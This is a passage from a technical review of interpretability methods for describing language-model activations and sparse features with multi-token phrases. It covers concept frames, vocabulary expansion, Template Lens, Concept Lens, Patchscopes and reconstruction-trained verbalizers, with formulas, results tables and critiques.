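$$\rho(\mathbf{A}, \mathbf{B}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k_1 k_2}} \sum_{j=1}^{\min(k_1,k_2)} \mathbf{a}_j^\top \mathbf{M}\, \mathbf{b}_j$$

where $\mathbf{M}$ is a fixed matrix that corrects for correlations among the unembedding rows. They then combine the frames of words with a shared meaning into an average, which they call a concept frame. The words come from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms, in a version that covers many languages. Less than 1 percent of its entries are single tokens in most of the models, so a method limited to single tokens would leave out nearly all of them.

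Their main evidence is that over 99 percent of words have linearly independent token vectors, as the definition of a frame requires. This is weak support for the claim that models encode words this way, because a handful of vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost always be independent, even if they are random. The researchers note that the high dimensionality makes independence easy to achieve.

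They also found that words have positive similarity to the frames of their own concepts and almost none to random frames. Some similarity is inevitable, since each concept frame is an average of those words. A stronger test would be to build each frame from some of a concept's synonyms and measure its similarity to the rest.

Valois and colleagues used concept frames to guide text generation, choosing from the model's most likely next tokens the one that best matched a frame. With Llama 3.1, they could move the text towards "woman" and away from "man", and the effect was stronger when they allowed more candidate tokens. But they measured success with the same similarity that the method maximizes, and they tested only this pair of concepts quantitatively. The published version, *The Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2025), covers four model families, including the vision-language model Qwen-2-VL.

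Matching by position also makes the similarity depend on the tokenizer. If the tokenizer splits one word into "un" and "happy" and the other word is the single token "happy", the formula compares "un" with "happy" and leaves out the second token of the longer word.

These experiments didn't include sparse features, and applying frames to them isn't straightforward. A feature has only one decoder vector. Comparing it with each row of a frame and adding up the results gives

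$$\mathbf{f}_{dec}\cdot\mathbf{u}(\text{black}) + \mathbf{f}_{dec}\cdot\mathbf{u}(\text{hole})$$

which is the sum of two entries in the logit list and has the same value for "hole black". The order that the frame preserves disappears. When Valois and colleagues test a text for a concept, they use the model's final vectors at several successive positions, one for each row of the frame. The equivalent for a feature would be its separate effects on the current position and on the next ones, $\mathbf{g}_0, \mathbf{g}_1, \dots$, and the score for "black hole" would be $\mathbf{g}_0\cdot\mathbf{u}(\text{black}) + \mathbf{g}_1\cdot\mathbf{u}(\text{hole})$. But $\mathbf{g}_1$ depends on where attention heads look and on whether the text already contains "black", so it can't come from the decoder vector alone.

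### Dependence on chosen text

None of the methods produces a complete sequence profile from fixed weights. They differ in how much text they need and what stays the same across inputs.

| Method | Same for every input | Depends on chosen text |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing earlier features | token lists and connections between features | active features, positions and attention |
| CircuitLens | encoder and decoder vectors | contributing tokens, groups and final description |
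| Interaction score | pairs suggested by weights, before testing | activations on the test sequences |
| Likelihood with and without the feature | decoder vector | the preceding text and all the probabilities |
| Frames | the vectors that represent each word | a feature's effect at each later position |

The interaction score comes closest to describing a feature independently of a corpus, because researchers can choose the test sequences from the vocabulary or a dictionary. But it measures the feature's response to a sequence in isolation. A feature for "Neil Young" might fire on the name alone but not in a sentence about someone else called Neil Young, or it might fire only after a mention of music. Researchers can check this by putting the same pair of tokens into several unrelated sentences and seeing whether the score changes.

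## Giving whole words and phrases their own entry

Sequence profiles test a feature on strings of tokens from the existing vocabulary. Another approach adds multi-token words and phrases to the list of candidates. For example, researchers compute one vector for "black hole" and rank it alongside the vectors of ordinary tokens, so a feature's list could include "black hole" between "galaxy" and "telescope".

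Giving a word or phrase its own entry requires a vector that represents the whole phrase and a way to come up with the phrase. The second has turned out to be harder.

### Why fragment vectors don't add up to a phrase

Every fragment already has a vector, so the simplest way to get a vector for a phrase is to add or average its fragments' vectors. But this ignores the fragments' order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector, as Gong, Huang and Wang point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026).

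Few real phrases collide in this way. The more basic problem with using the mean to describe features is that a phrase's score is just the average of its tokens' scores, so it can never exceed the highest of them, and a reader could work it out from the single-token list. A feature that promotes "black" for any reason would also raise "black coffee" and "black market". Rescaling the vectors to equal length changes the numbers but adds no information about the combination. That information has to come from the model's own processing of the phrase.

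### New entries in the vocabulary

Splitting words also costs money, because many providers charge by the token. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found in *Defragmenting Language Models* that Qwen3's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia, an Indian language, as for the same text in English. One remedy is vocabulary expansion, which gives multi-token words their own input embedding and output row in an already trained model.

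Kaplan and colleagues built such entries from vectors that the model itself assembles. For each word, they took the vector $\mathbf{r}$ from the earliest layer $\ell$ whose last-token vector made Llama-2-7b repeat the whole word in their repetition test. If no layer's vector worked, they left the word out.

The vector $\mathbf{r}$ is in the coordinates of a middle layer, so it can't serve as an embedding or an output row yet. To convert it, the team ran the existing single tokens through the model one by one and recorded their vectors at layer $\ell$. They then fitted two rotations, one that brings these vectors as close as possible to the tokens' embeddings and one that does the same for their output rows. Applied to $\mathbf{r}$, the rotations $\mathbf{T}_{\ell,E}$ and $\mathbf{T}_{\ell,U}$ give provisional entries for the new word:

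$$\hat{\mathbf{e}} = \mathbf{T}_{\ell,E}\,\mathbf{r}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{u}} = \mathbf{T}_{\ell,U}\,\mathbf{r}$$

A short training run then adjusted all the new entries with two shared correction matrices while the rest of the model stayed frozen. The researchers compared these entries with ones made by averaging each word's fragment vectors and applying the same adjustment.

| Text | New entry is top prediction: mean of fragments | New entry is top prediction: assembled vector | All tokens correct: original model | All tokens correct: mean of fragments | All tokens correct: assembled vector |
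|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 7.1% | 17.1% | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| PubMed abstracts | 12.3% | 18.0% | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 11.7% | 40.2% | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The first two columns of percentages cover only places where the next word was one of the new entries. The assembled vectors did better than the mean on all three kinds of text, and they hardly affected the model's overall accuracy. In English, however, the model still sometimes predicted a word's first fragment instead of its new entry. One of the two was the top prediction in 28.4 percent of these places, and in about two fifths of those it was the fragment. Any ranking that mixes phrases and tokens has the same problem, because their scores may not be on a common scale.

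#### Fourteen languages

Mehta and colleagues tried the method in fourteen languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. For most languages in non-Latin scripts, the assembled vectors beat every simpler starting point, in several cases by about 20 points on the benchmarks. For languages in Latin script, the mean of the fragments did best. The assembled vectors also did poorly in languages the model doesn't officially support, probably because its internal vectors for them are weaker.

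The mean is therefore of some use, even though it can't represent order. But the researchers trained the new embeddings after setting their starting values, so their scores show which vector is the better starting point for training, which may not be the one that represents the word.

They also found that models assemble parts of a word before the whole word. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could repeat "Lay" from the first layer's vector at "ay", but could repeat "Layla" only from the fifth layer's vector at "la". Their extension of the method, FragMend, also adds such intermediate strings to the vocabulary, which gave two to three times as many new entries from 1,000 training texts.

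A string like "the" occurs inside both "they" and "either", and each occurrence gives a different vector. The researchers compared averaging the vectors with keeping the one that the model decoded at the earliest layer. On a reading test in Odia, keeping the earliest gave 62.5 percent and averaging gave 58.9, but in Amharic the two methods scored almost the same. They also preferred vectors from standalone words, because "cat" by itself should represent the animal better than the first letters of "caterpillar" do. Phrases have the same problem. "New York" has one vector before a full stop and another inside "New York Times", so giving it a single entry requires choosing one vector or combining them.

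#### What the new rows would add to a feature's lists

The new entries would fit directly into a single-token profile. The product $\mathbf{f}_{enc}\cdot\mathbf{e}$ would place "northeastern" in the de-embedding list, and $\mathbf{f}_{dec}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ would place it in the logit list.

The first product is hard to interpret. When the unmodified model reads "northeastern", its first layer receives the embedding of "astern" at the last position, not $\mathbf{e}$. The score measures how strongly the word would push the feature if the word were a single token. As the layer-20 feature for "all" showed, a later feature can respond to a word without aligning with the word's embedding. The second product is easier to interpret, as a direct push towards writing the whole word, but it leaves out everything that later layers do.

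Vocabulary expansion thus lets the lists include whole words and phrases, but it doesn't give those entries the vectors they need for researchers to compare them with the middle layers.

### Template Lens

Template Lens, an extension of the J-lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses a fixed bank of phrase vectors. Gong and colleagues built their own version for comparison. For each phrase, they generated 200 beginnings of ordinary sentences that the phrase would naturally continue, none of which contained the phrase or its main words. The model read each beginning, and they recorded the residual stream at its last token. The vector for phrase $C$ at layer $\ell$ is

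$$\mathbf{t}_\ell(C) = \left(\mathbf{\Sigma}_\ell + \lambda\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\left(\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell(C) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell\right)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell(C)$ is the average over the beginnings for $C$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell$ is the average over the beginnings for all phrases. The covariance matrix $\mathbf{\Sigma}_\ell$ measures how much the vectors vary in each direction, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable.

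The subtraction removes whatever all the beginnings share. The inverse then shrinks the result along directions that vary a lot regardless of the phrase. Suppose the average for "black hole" differs from the overall average by 2 in each of two dimensions, with a variance of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. Ignoring $\lambda$, the phrase's vector is $(0.5, 2)$, so the second dimension, which varies less, counts for more.

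The resulting vector describes the model's state just before it would write the phrase. It can separate "black hole" from "black coffee" because the two phrases follow different kinds of sentences. It can also pick up the topic of those sentences, in which case the "black hole" vector would partly be a vector for astronomy.

The original bank contained 12,800 concepts. Gong and colleagues made a larger bank of 38,400, which required about 7.7 million beginnings. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers two ready-made banks for Qwen3.6-27B, with 13,174 and 13,731 entries. These include "ice cream", "New Zealand" and "what this means". The last gives English an entry close in meaning to 什么意思, a Chinese token in the J-lens lists for that model.

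### Concept Lens

To avoid depending on a fixed bank, Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens collects candidate phrases separately for each activation, then derives a vector for each candidate. Their main example uses layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

The text describes the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light, and stops before the answer, "event horizon". The researchers expect the model to represent "black hole" as an intermediate step, although the phrase is not in the text. The J-lens ranks "black" eighth.

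#### Proposing candidates

Concept Lens uses such tokens as clues, taking seeds from three ranges within the first 100 tokens of the J-lens ranking so that they don't all come from the highest ranks. Each prompt contains the original text, a statement that a concept comes to mind on reading it, and the seed as the concept's first token. The same model then continues the prompt. Given "black" and a text about gravity and light, it can complete "black hole".

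The search allows up to four tokens per candidate and keeps at most 25 candidates per layer. It also drops any candidate that is the beginning of a longer one, so it would drop "New York" whenever it kept "New York Times".

#### Deriving a vector

The next prompt, called the carrier, asks the model to remember a concept, names the candidate, and continues with the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Only the candidate changes from run to run. Differences between the activations at the words about Paris must therefore come from the candidate. The vector is a weighted average over these positions:

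$$\mathbf{v}_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\left(\mathbf{h}_t(C) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_t\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t(C)$ is the activation at position $t$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_t$ is the average activation there over 300 single-token words. Those words also determine the weights $\alpha_t$. A position gets more weight the better its activations agree with the words' J-lens vectors, and none if they disagree. Because the model reads the candidate as running text, "black hole" and "hole black" produce different activations.

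#### Moving the vector to another layer

In Llama-3.1-8B, the carrier vector comes from layer 27, but the activation in the example comes from layer 24. The J-lens matrices $\mathbf{J}_c$ and $\mathbf{J}_s$ map the carrier layer and the source layer to the last layer. The researchers look for a vector at the source layer whose average effect on the last layer matches that of the carrier vector:

$$\mathbf{v}_C^{(s)} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{v}}\left\{\left\|\mathbf{J}_s\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{J}_c\mathbf{v}_C\right\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{v}\|_2^2\right\}$$

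The second term prevents the solution from becoming very long to reproduce an effect that the source layer can barely produce. If $\mathbf{J}_s$ scales a direction by $\sigma$, the solution keeps a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ of the desired effect in that direction. With $\lambda = 1$, it keeps 90 percent where $\sigma = 3$ and 20 percent where $\sigma = 0.5$. In the layers the researchers checked, the typical loss was below 0.3 percent of the effect's squared length.

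#### Scoring

Finally, the lens maps the activation $\mathbf{h}$ and the candidate's vector to the last layer, applies the model's usual rescaling, and compares their directions. Leaving out factors that are the same for every candidate, the scores are

$$\text{phrase: } \cos\left(\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{J}_s\mathbf{v}_C^{(s)}),\ \mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{J}_s\mathbf{h})\right), \qquad \text{token: } \cos\left(\mathbf{w}_v,\ \mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{J}_s\mathbf{h})\right)$$

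where $\mathbf{w}_v$ is the unembedding row of token $v$. Phrases and tokens compete in a single ranking. In the example, "black hole" comes first. The score takes no account of how probable the phrase was during the proposal stage, so a familiar expression gets no bonus for being familiar.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* uses the name "concept lens" for a different method, which transforms a model's internal vectors before doing arithmetic with word meanings. Untransformed vectors solved word analogies only about half the time, which is another reason to be cautious about comparing them directly.

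### Whether the derived vectors identify the phrase

A phrase has no J-lens vector of its own to check the derived vector against, so, like earlier studies of word assembly, Gong and colleagues used words that have one. They split each of 500 single-token words into two tokens ("air" and "port" for "airport"), derived a vector from the split form, and looked for its closest match among the 500 J-lens vectors. The closest match was the right word in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases across five models. When they used the mean of the two fragments' vectors instead, the match was right in at most 66.8 percent of cases, and with the first fragment's vector alone, in at most 58.2 percent.

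In a follow-up with the R-lens, the J-lens variant for early layers, the right word ranked in the top ten of the whole vocabulary at least 99.6 percent of the time in all three models tested. The two vectors therefore share enough to identify a word, but their cosine similarity was typically only 0.34 to 0.45, so each also contains much that the other lacks.

The test covers only common words in unusual spellings. Technical terms and names might work less well, but they have no reference vector to test against.

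A smaller test addresses the "black hole" and "black coffee" problem. The researchers found 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token, with a text pointing to each concept. A pair counts as a success only if both texts favour their own concept over the other. The derived vectors separated between 19 and 26 pairs, depending on the model. When the researchers assigned the vectors to the wrong concepts in three of the models, only 4 to 6 pairs succeeded. The mean of the token vectors separated 18 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 22 for the derived vectors, but only 7 in each of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B. The derived vectors clearly contain information beyond the first token, but they failed on roughly a third to a half of the pairs.

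### Finding concepts that the text doesn't name

The main benchmark has 2,400 clozes (texts with a missing ending) like the one about the black hole. Each describes a concept of two to four tokens without naming it and stops before stating one of its properties. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote them from concepts and answers that the researchers supplied. A little over a third of the concepts are single written words that the tokenizer splits, such as "blackmail", and the rest have several words. A method succeeds on a cloze if it ranks the concept among the top ten in at least one layer within a middle range fixed in advance.

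| Model | Target proposed (J-lens / R-lens) | Top ten, Concept Lens (J-lens / R-lens) | Top ten, Template Lens | Top ten with target supplied (J-lens / R-lens / Template Lens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2% / 63.6% | 44.3% / 61.9% | 19.9% | 91.9% / 95.9% / 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4% / 60.8% | 37.4% / 52.6% | 22.2% | 90.9% / 90.6% / 69.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% / 65.6% | 31.5% / 55.7% | 21.0% | 98.8% / 90.5% / 73.2% |
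| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1% / 43.0% | 23.1% / 40.3% | 21.9% | 80.2% / 90.6% / 78.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4% / 75.5% | 46.5% / 61.8% | 23.5% | 83.3% / 81.8% / 80.8% |
| Average | 43.5% / 61.7% | 36.6% / 54.5% | 21.7% | 89.0% / 89.9% / 74.0% |

The main difficulty is finding the candidates. Supplying the target raises the J-lens average from 36.6 to 89.0 percent. Template Lens also has this problem, because even the enlarged bank contains only 25.7 percent of the targets. A bank of the original size would have contained 10.8 percent.

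When a phrase is in its bank, Template Lens does nearly as well as Concept Lens. It ranks 77 to 91 percent of the targets in its bank among the top ten, and Concept Lens with the J-lens does so for 76 to 93 percent of the targets it proposes. The phrases in the bank are more common and may be easier, but Concept Lens with the J-lens seems to lead mainly because it has better coverage.

The scores with the target supplied come from unequal tests, though they suggest a larger difference between the two kinds of vector. A target in Concept Lens competes with the vocabulary and at most 25 other phrases per layer, whereas one in Template Lens competes with the vocabulary and 38,400 phrases. A fair comparison would put both kinds of vector into the same bank.

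#### Clues from the text

The proposal stage reads the original text, so it can identify the target without any help from the activation. Gong and colleagues measured how often this happens by leaving out the clue tokens and having the model propose concepts from the text alone. It proposed the target in 43.0 to 70.6 percent of the clozes. Four of the five models did better this way than with J-lens clues. R-lens clues usually helped, but in Qwen3.6-27B they reduced the share from 61.7 to 43.0 percent.

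A proposed phrase is therefore no evidence of what the activation contains. That evidence has to come from the scoring stage, which another experiment tested. The researchers took pairs of clozes about different concepts, pooled their candidates, and scored the pool once with the activation from the right text and once with the activation from the partner text. In Qwen3.6-27B, the target was in the top ten 68.9 percent of the time with the right activation and 3.6 percent with the wrong one. The drop was also large in the other models, so the ranking depends on the activation.

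It is much less precise at identifying the right phrase. Each pool had at most 50 candidates, and even with the right activation, the target ranked first in only 5.1 to 13.3 percent of cases. The experiment used one layer per model, which makes success harder than in the main benchmark. If the two concepts in a pair come from different fields, a vector that encoded little more than the topic would do well in the swap.

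#### Comparison with continuation likelihood

A language model can also rank phrases without a lens, by how probable they are as continuations. Gong and colleagues compared this ranking with the lens ranking on targets that the model had proposed from the text alone. They measured likelihood as the average log-probability per token.

| Model | Top ten, Concept Lens | Top ten, likelihood | First place, Concept Lens | First place, likelihood |
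|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3% | 70.6% | 47.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.6% | 72.6% | 24.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.1% | 82.4% | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.2% | 84.4% | 24.3% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.0% | 88.1% | 26.1% | 24.7% |

Concept Lens easily outperforms likelihood in the two smallest models, but the two methods are close in the other three. Concept Lens is scored by its best rank across 26 to 52 layers, while likelihood produces only one rank. This advantage alone could explain the small leads in the larger models.

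#### When the concept may not be there

A cloze shows which concept a person would need to solve it, but the model may solve it without using that concept. "Gravity", "light" and "boundary" occur together with "event horizon" in many texts, so a model could learn to predict the answer directly from the description, without representing "black hole". The lens would then correctly omit "black hole", but the benchmark would count the omission as a failure. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't guarantee that the model represents the concept.

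Results on reworded prompts show how much this could matter. The researchers put 1,518 of the clozes into three other forms, such as a direct question, keeping the description and answer the same. With the J-lens, Concept Lens found 43 to 56 percent of the targets in Gemma-3-12B but only 0.3 to 4.2 percent in Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B may not form the concepts under these wordings, or it may form them in a way the lens misses, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two.

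### Swapping one concept for another

Interventions give stronger evidence that the model uses the vectors. For each pair of clozes, Gong and colleagues ran the model on one text, removed the activation's component along that text's concept vector, and added the vector for the partner concept. They had used the partner's text beforehand to measure how much to add. A swap counts as clean if the partner's answer enters the ten most probable continuations and the original answer leaves them.

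Clean swaps occurred in 15.7 to 59.4 percent of the 2,400 trials, depending on the model and on which lens moved the vectors between layers. Adding random vectors of matching strength produced clean swaps at most 1.6 percent of the time. Removing the original concept without adding the new one pushed the original answer out of the top ten in more than half the trials, but rarely brought in the partner's answer.

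The model's later computation therefore responds to these vectors as expected from their labels. It is less certain that the model uses the concept as an intermediate step. A vector for "black hole" is bound to have something in common with "event horizon", so removing it could suppress the answer directly, even if the model never used the concept to find it.

Only 1.4 to 9.8 percent of Template Lens's swaps were clean, which may be partly due to its formula. The inverse covariance makes $\mathbf{t}_\ell(C)$ good at detecting a phrase in an activation, but the model may add a different vector when it represents that phrase. Sparse features have separate encoder and decoder vectors for the same reason. The plain difference $\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell(C)-\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell$ might have produced more clean swaps.

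### Preparation costs

Concept Lens needs little preparation once a J-lens exists. For Qwen3.6-27B, calibrating it across 52 layers took at most 0.1 hours on an A100 GPU. Preparing Template Lens took 20 to 30 GPU-hours and $1,500 to $2,000 in fees for outside models. Gong and colleagues estimate that Oracle Lens, a trained system that translates activations into free text, would need 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours for a single layer. Template Lens is faster in use, taking 0.56 seconds per prompt compared with 4.4 for Concept Lens.

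Researchers could combine the two approaches to describe features. A carrier prompt needs one run per phrase instead of 200, so they could use it to fill a large fixed bank with little compute. They could then compare every feature in a model with the same bank.

### A decoder vector in place of the activation

All of these experiments read activations. To describe a sparse feature, its decoder vector would have to take the activation's place in the scoring formula. The algebra allows this. Let $\mathbf{p}_C$ be the phrase's vector after the J-lens map and the final rescaling, shortened to length 1, and let $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ be the fixed part of that rescaling. If the activation is a sum of feature contributions $z_i\mathbf{f}_{dec}^{(i)}$ and a remainder, the phrase's score before division by the activation's overall size is

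$$\mathbf{p}_C\cdot\mathbf{\Gamma}\mathbf{J}_\ell\mathbf{h} = \sum_i z_i\left(\mathbf{p}_C\cdot\mathbf{\Gamma}\mathbf{J}_\ell\mathbf{f}_{dec}^{(i)}\right) + \text{remainder}$$

The bracketed expression is how much one unit of the feature's activation adds to the phrase's score. It is the phrase's equivalent of an entry in the corrected logit list.

For example, the feature in the invented four-token model had the total effect $(1, -1, 4)$ after the correction for later layers, and its list was "green", "Tuesday", "the", "Monday". We can now add an entry for "Monday morning" with the vector $(0, -1, 2)$, taking $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ as the identity.

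| Candidate | Vector | Product with total effect | Product divided by candidate's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | (0, −1, 2) | 9 | 4.02 |
| green | (1, 1, 2) | 8 | 3.27 |
| Tuesday | (2, −1, 1) | 7 | 2.86 |
| the | (1, 0, 1) | 5 | 3.54 |
| Monday | (1, 2, 0) | −1 | −0.45 |

The phrase comes first in both columns, but its raw score of 9 is arbitrary because the length of a derived vector has no meaning. Halving the vector would put the phrase below "the". Dividing by length makes the comparison fair, but it also reorders the ordinary tokens, moving "the" from fourth place to second. A list that includes phrases will therefore differ from the usual logit list even in its single-token entries.

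The length of the decoder vector affects all candidates equally, so it doesn't matter. $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ has to start after the MLP in the feature's layer, because that is where a transcoder feature writes to the residual stream. The substitution also has the same weaknesses as the J-lens, including its dependence on a corpus.

Finding candidates would be harder than before. A decoder vector comes with no text, so "black" would have to be extended to "black hole" without context such as a mention of gravity. The model could extend it from the single-token list alone, but it would probably produce the most common phrases that begin with "black". Passages that activate the feature could supply context, but then the description would depend on which passages were chosen. A large fixed bank of phrases avoids this, and scoring it takes little compute. For one layer of GPT-2 small, comparing 24,576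 features with 38,400 phrases is a single matrix multiplication.

The difference in models is another obstacle. Gong and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models with at least eight billion parameters. Asking GPT-2 small to remember a concept may have little effect, and the J-lens already works poorly on that model.

Template Lens offers a simpler version, the product $\mathbf{t}_\ell(C)\cdot\mathbf{f}_{dec}$. It measures how far the feature moves the residual stream towards the state that precedes the phrase. It doesn't need a J-lens, but it needs a bank for the feature's own layer.

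### Phrase vectors against an encoder vector

On the input side, the position where researchers record the phrase's vector is decisive. A feature for "Neil Young", for example, reads the residual stream at "Young". None of the methods produces a vector that can be used directly in this comparison.

| Method | Position of the recorded activation | Obstacle for an encoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary expansion | last token of the word | layer varies from word to word, and the rotations move the vector to the embeddings or output rows |
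| Template Lens | just before the phrase | model hasn't read the phrase yet |
| Concept Lens | several tokens after the phrase | feature may be active only at the phrase itself |

Moving a Concept Lens vector to the feature's layer doesn't help. The calculation finds a vector with the right average effect on the output and shrinks directions that have little effect on the output. An encoder vector may read those directions, for example if the feature passes a later layer information that seldom changes the next word.

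The suitable vector is the one that the MLP actually receives at the phrase's last token, after attention and the usual rescaling. Take $n$ texts that contain the phrase, call these vectors $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$, and let $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_C$ be their average. Then

$$\mathbf{f}_{enc}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}}_C + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{f}_{enc}\cdot\mathbf{x}_k + b\right)$$

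The right side is the average of the feature's total input when the model reads the phrase. Scoring phrase vectors against an encoder vector is therefore equivalent to running the model on each phrase and recording the feature, as the interaction score does. A stored bank of phrase vectors avoids repeating those runs for new features, but it adds no information. The average can also be negative even if the feature is active in a few of the texts.

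The length of the phrase vectors matters more here than on the output side, because the bias sets a threshold for activation. If the vectors are all scaled to length 1, their products with $\mathbf{f}_{enc}$ can still rank the phrases, but they can't show whether any phrase activates the feature. The score also needs a control for the last token. For "Neil Young", subtracting the average vector for "Young" after other first names leaves the part of the score that depends on "Neil".

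Nobody appears to have tested either substitution. Gong and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoder features as a separate approach and apply Concept Lens only to activations. The larger public Template Lens bank includes phrases that its makers found with the help of sparse autoencoders, but they did not use the phrases to describe features.

A good first test for decoder vectors would be to split words that are normally single tokens. One could choose features with a word such as "airport" at the top of their corrected logit lists, derive a vector for the word from "air" and "port", and check whether it ranks as high as the original token. The next test could use features for phrases such as "social security". Their lists should rank "social security" well above "social media" and "national security", and adding the decoder vector to the residual stream should make the model more likely to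 write the full phrase.

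## Describing a vector in free text

Every method so far can return only entries from a list of candidates, and Concept Lens failed mostly because the right phrase wasn't on its list. A language model can instead write a description from the vector one token at a time, so it can produce "black hole" or a whole sentence. But language models write fluently whether or not the vector supports what they write, so a plausible description is weak evidence of what the vector represents.

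### Inserting a vector into a prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gave this approach its general form. A researcher runs a model on a source text $S$ and records the vector at position $i$ in layer $\ell$. The model then reads a separate target prompt $T$, which contains a placeholder such as "x" at position $i^*$. At layer $\ell^*$, the researcher overwrites the placeholder's vector:

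$$\mathbf{h}^{(\ell^*)}_{i^*}(T) \leftarrow f\left(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}_i(S)\right)$$

The function $f$ can convert the vector to other coordinates, but often it leaves the vector unchanged. The model then generates text as usual. The input to this run doesn't include the source text, so anything specific to that text has to come through the vector.

Kaplan and colleagues used this method when they had a model repeat a word from a single vector. Their results show that a model can often write out a multi-token unit from one activation.

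In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used the same kind of insertion to have a model explain its own internal vectors, and concluded that it can interpret "any concept at any complexity". Neither method trains the model to describe vectors, so it has not learned to keep its descriptions faithful to them.

### Word associations

Suppose a text describes a purple broccoli. The vector at "broccoli" may carry the colour, but a model asked to describe that vector may still write "green" if it has mostly read about green broccoli. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the Gong who wrote Concept Lens) measured this effect in four language models. It gave them sentences such as "Here is a purple broccoli", inserted the noun's vector into a question that offered two colours, and counted how often the answer matched the sentence.

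Without context, a model has a strong default colour for some nouns but not for others. Answers matched the sentence less often for nouns with a default colour. The drop averaged 18.84 percent and ranged from 11.84 to 28.47 percent across the models.

Their remedy, BALOR, estimates the model's associations and subtracts them. It runs the target prompt once with the inserted vector and once with the ordinary word "broccoli" in its place. If $\mathbf{l}$ and $\mathbf{l}^*$ are the output scores from the two runs, the corrected scores are

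$$(1+\alpha)\,\mathbf{l} - \alpha\,\mathbf{l}^*$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The following invented scores show how this works with $\alpha = 1$.

| Colour in the vector | Green / purple with vector | Green / purple with ordinary word | Green / purple after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| purple | 5 / 4 | 6 / 2 | 4 / 6 |
| green | 7 / 1 | 6 / 2 | 8 / 0 |
| none | 3 / 3 | 6 / 2 | 0 / 4 |

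The correction recovers "purple" in the first row and keeps "green" in the second. But it also returns "purple" when the vector contains no colour, because subtracting a preference for green leaves a preference for purple. In the experiments, the sentence always stated the less typical colour, so this error would have counted as a success.

The team also tested prompts that left the answer open. These are harder to pass by accident, since suppressing "green" still leaves many other colours.

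| Model | Two options, uncorrected | Two options, BALOR | Open answer, uncorrected | Open answer, BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 37.1% | 49.4% | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1b | 39.1% | 71.7% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3-8b | 23.4% | 56.4% | 11.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-4b | 48.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 68.9% |

The table covers only nouns with a preferred colour. The open answers show that the vectors often contained the stated colour but that the uncorrected method usually failed to report it. They also suggest that the problem is worse in free text than in a choice between two words.

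Phrases add another source of error, because each word of a description depends on the words before it as well as on the vector. A vector may lead the model to write "black", and the model may then add "hole" only because the two words often occur together. To check for this, one can keep "black" in the answer and replace the vector. If "hole" has a probability of 0.40 with the original vector and 0.38 with an unrelated one, the vector contributed almost nothing to the second word. BALOR could reduce this error too, but Gong, Yang and colleagues tested it on attributes such as colour, gender and age, not on identifying phrases.

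### Training by reconstruction

Another remedy is to train the describing model so that it has to use the vector. Oracle Lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the J-lens. According to Gong and colleagues, training Oracle Lens begins with a reconstructor, a model that turns a phrase into a direction in the residual stream. The reconstructor produces directions for a large dictionary of phrases, and a decomposition step expresses recorded activations in terms of those directions. The phrases selected in this step become the training answers for the oracle, a language model that receives an activation and writes phrases. Further training favours phrases from which the original activation can be rebuilt.

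The finished oracle can write phrases that aren't in the dictionary. But its first training answers all come from the dictionary, so it may be less reliable on phrases far from any entry in it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, rely on reconstruction more directly. They train two models together, a verbalizer to describe an activation in ordinary language and a reconstructor to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A description is judged by how accurately the reconstructor rebuilds the activation. The descriptions can be much longer than a phrase, and researchers have tried the method in audits, which examine a model for problems in its behaviour.

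#### What reconstruction rewards

Reconstruction partly addresses the problem of word associations. If the verbalizer writes "green" for a vector that encodes purple, the rebuilt vector should encode the wrong color, and training should make the mistake less likely.

An invented example shows how strong this pressure is for names. Suppose the activation for "Neil Young", after subtracting the average activation, is $(3, 1)$. The first number represents a singer called Neil, and the second distinguishes Neil Young from Neil Diamond, whose activation is $(3, -1)$. The squared length of the activation is 10, so a description with squared error $E$ recovers a share $1 - E/10$ of it.

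| Description | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Young | (3, 1) | 0 | 100% |
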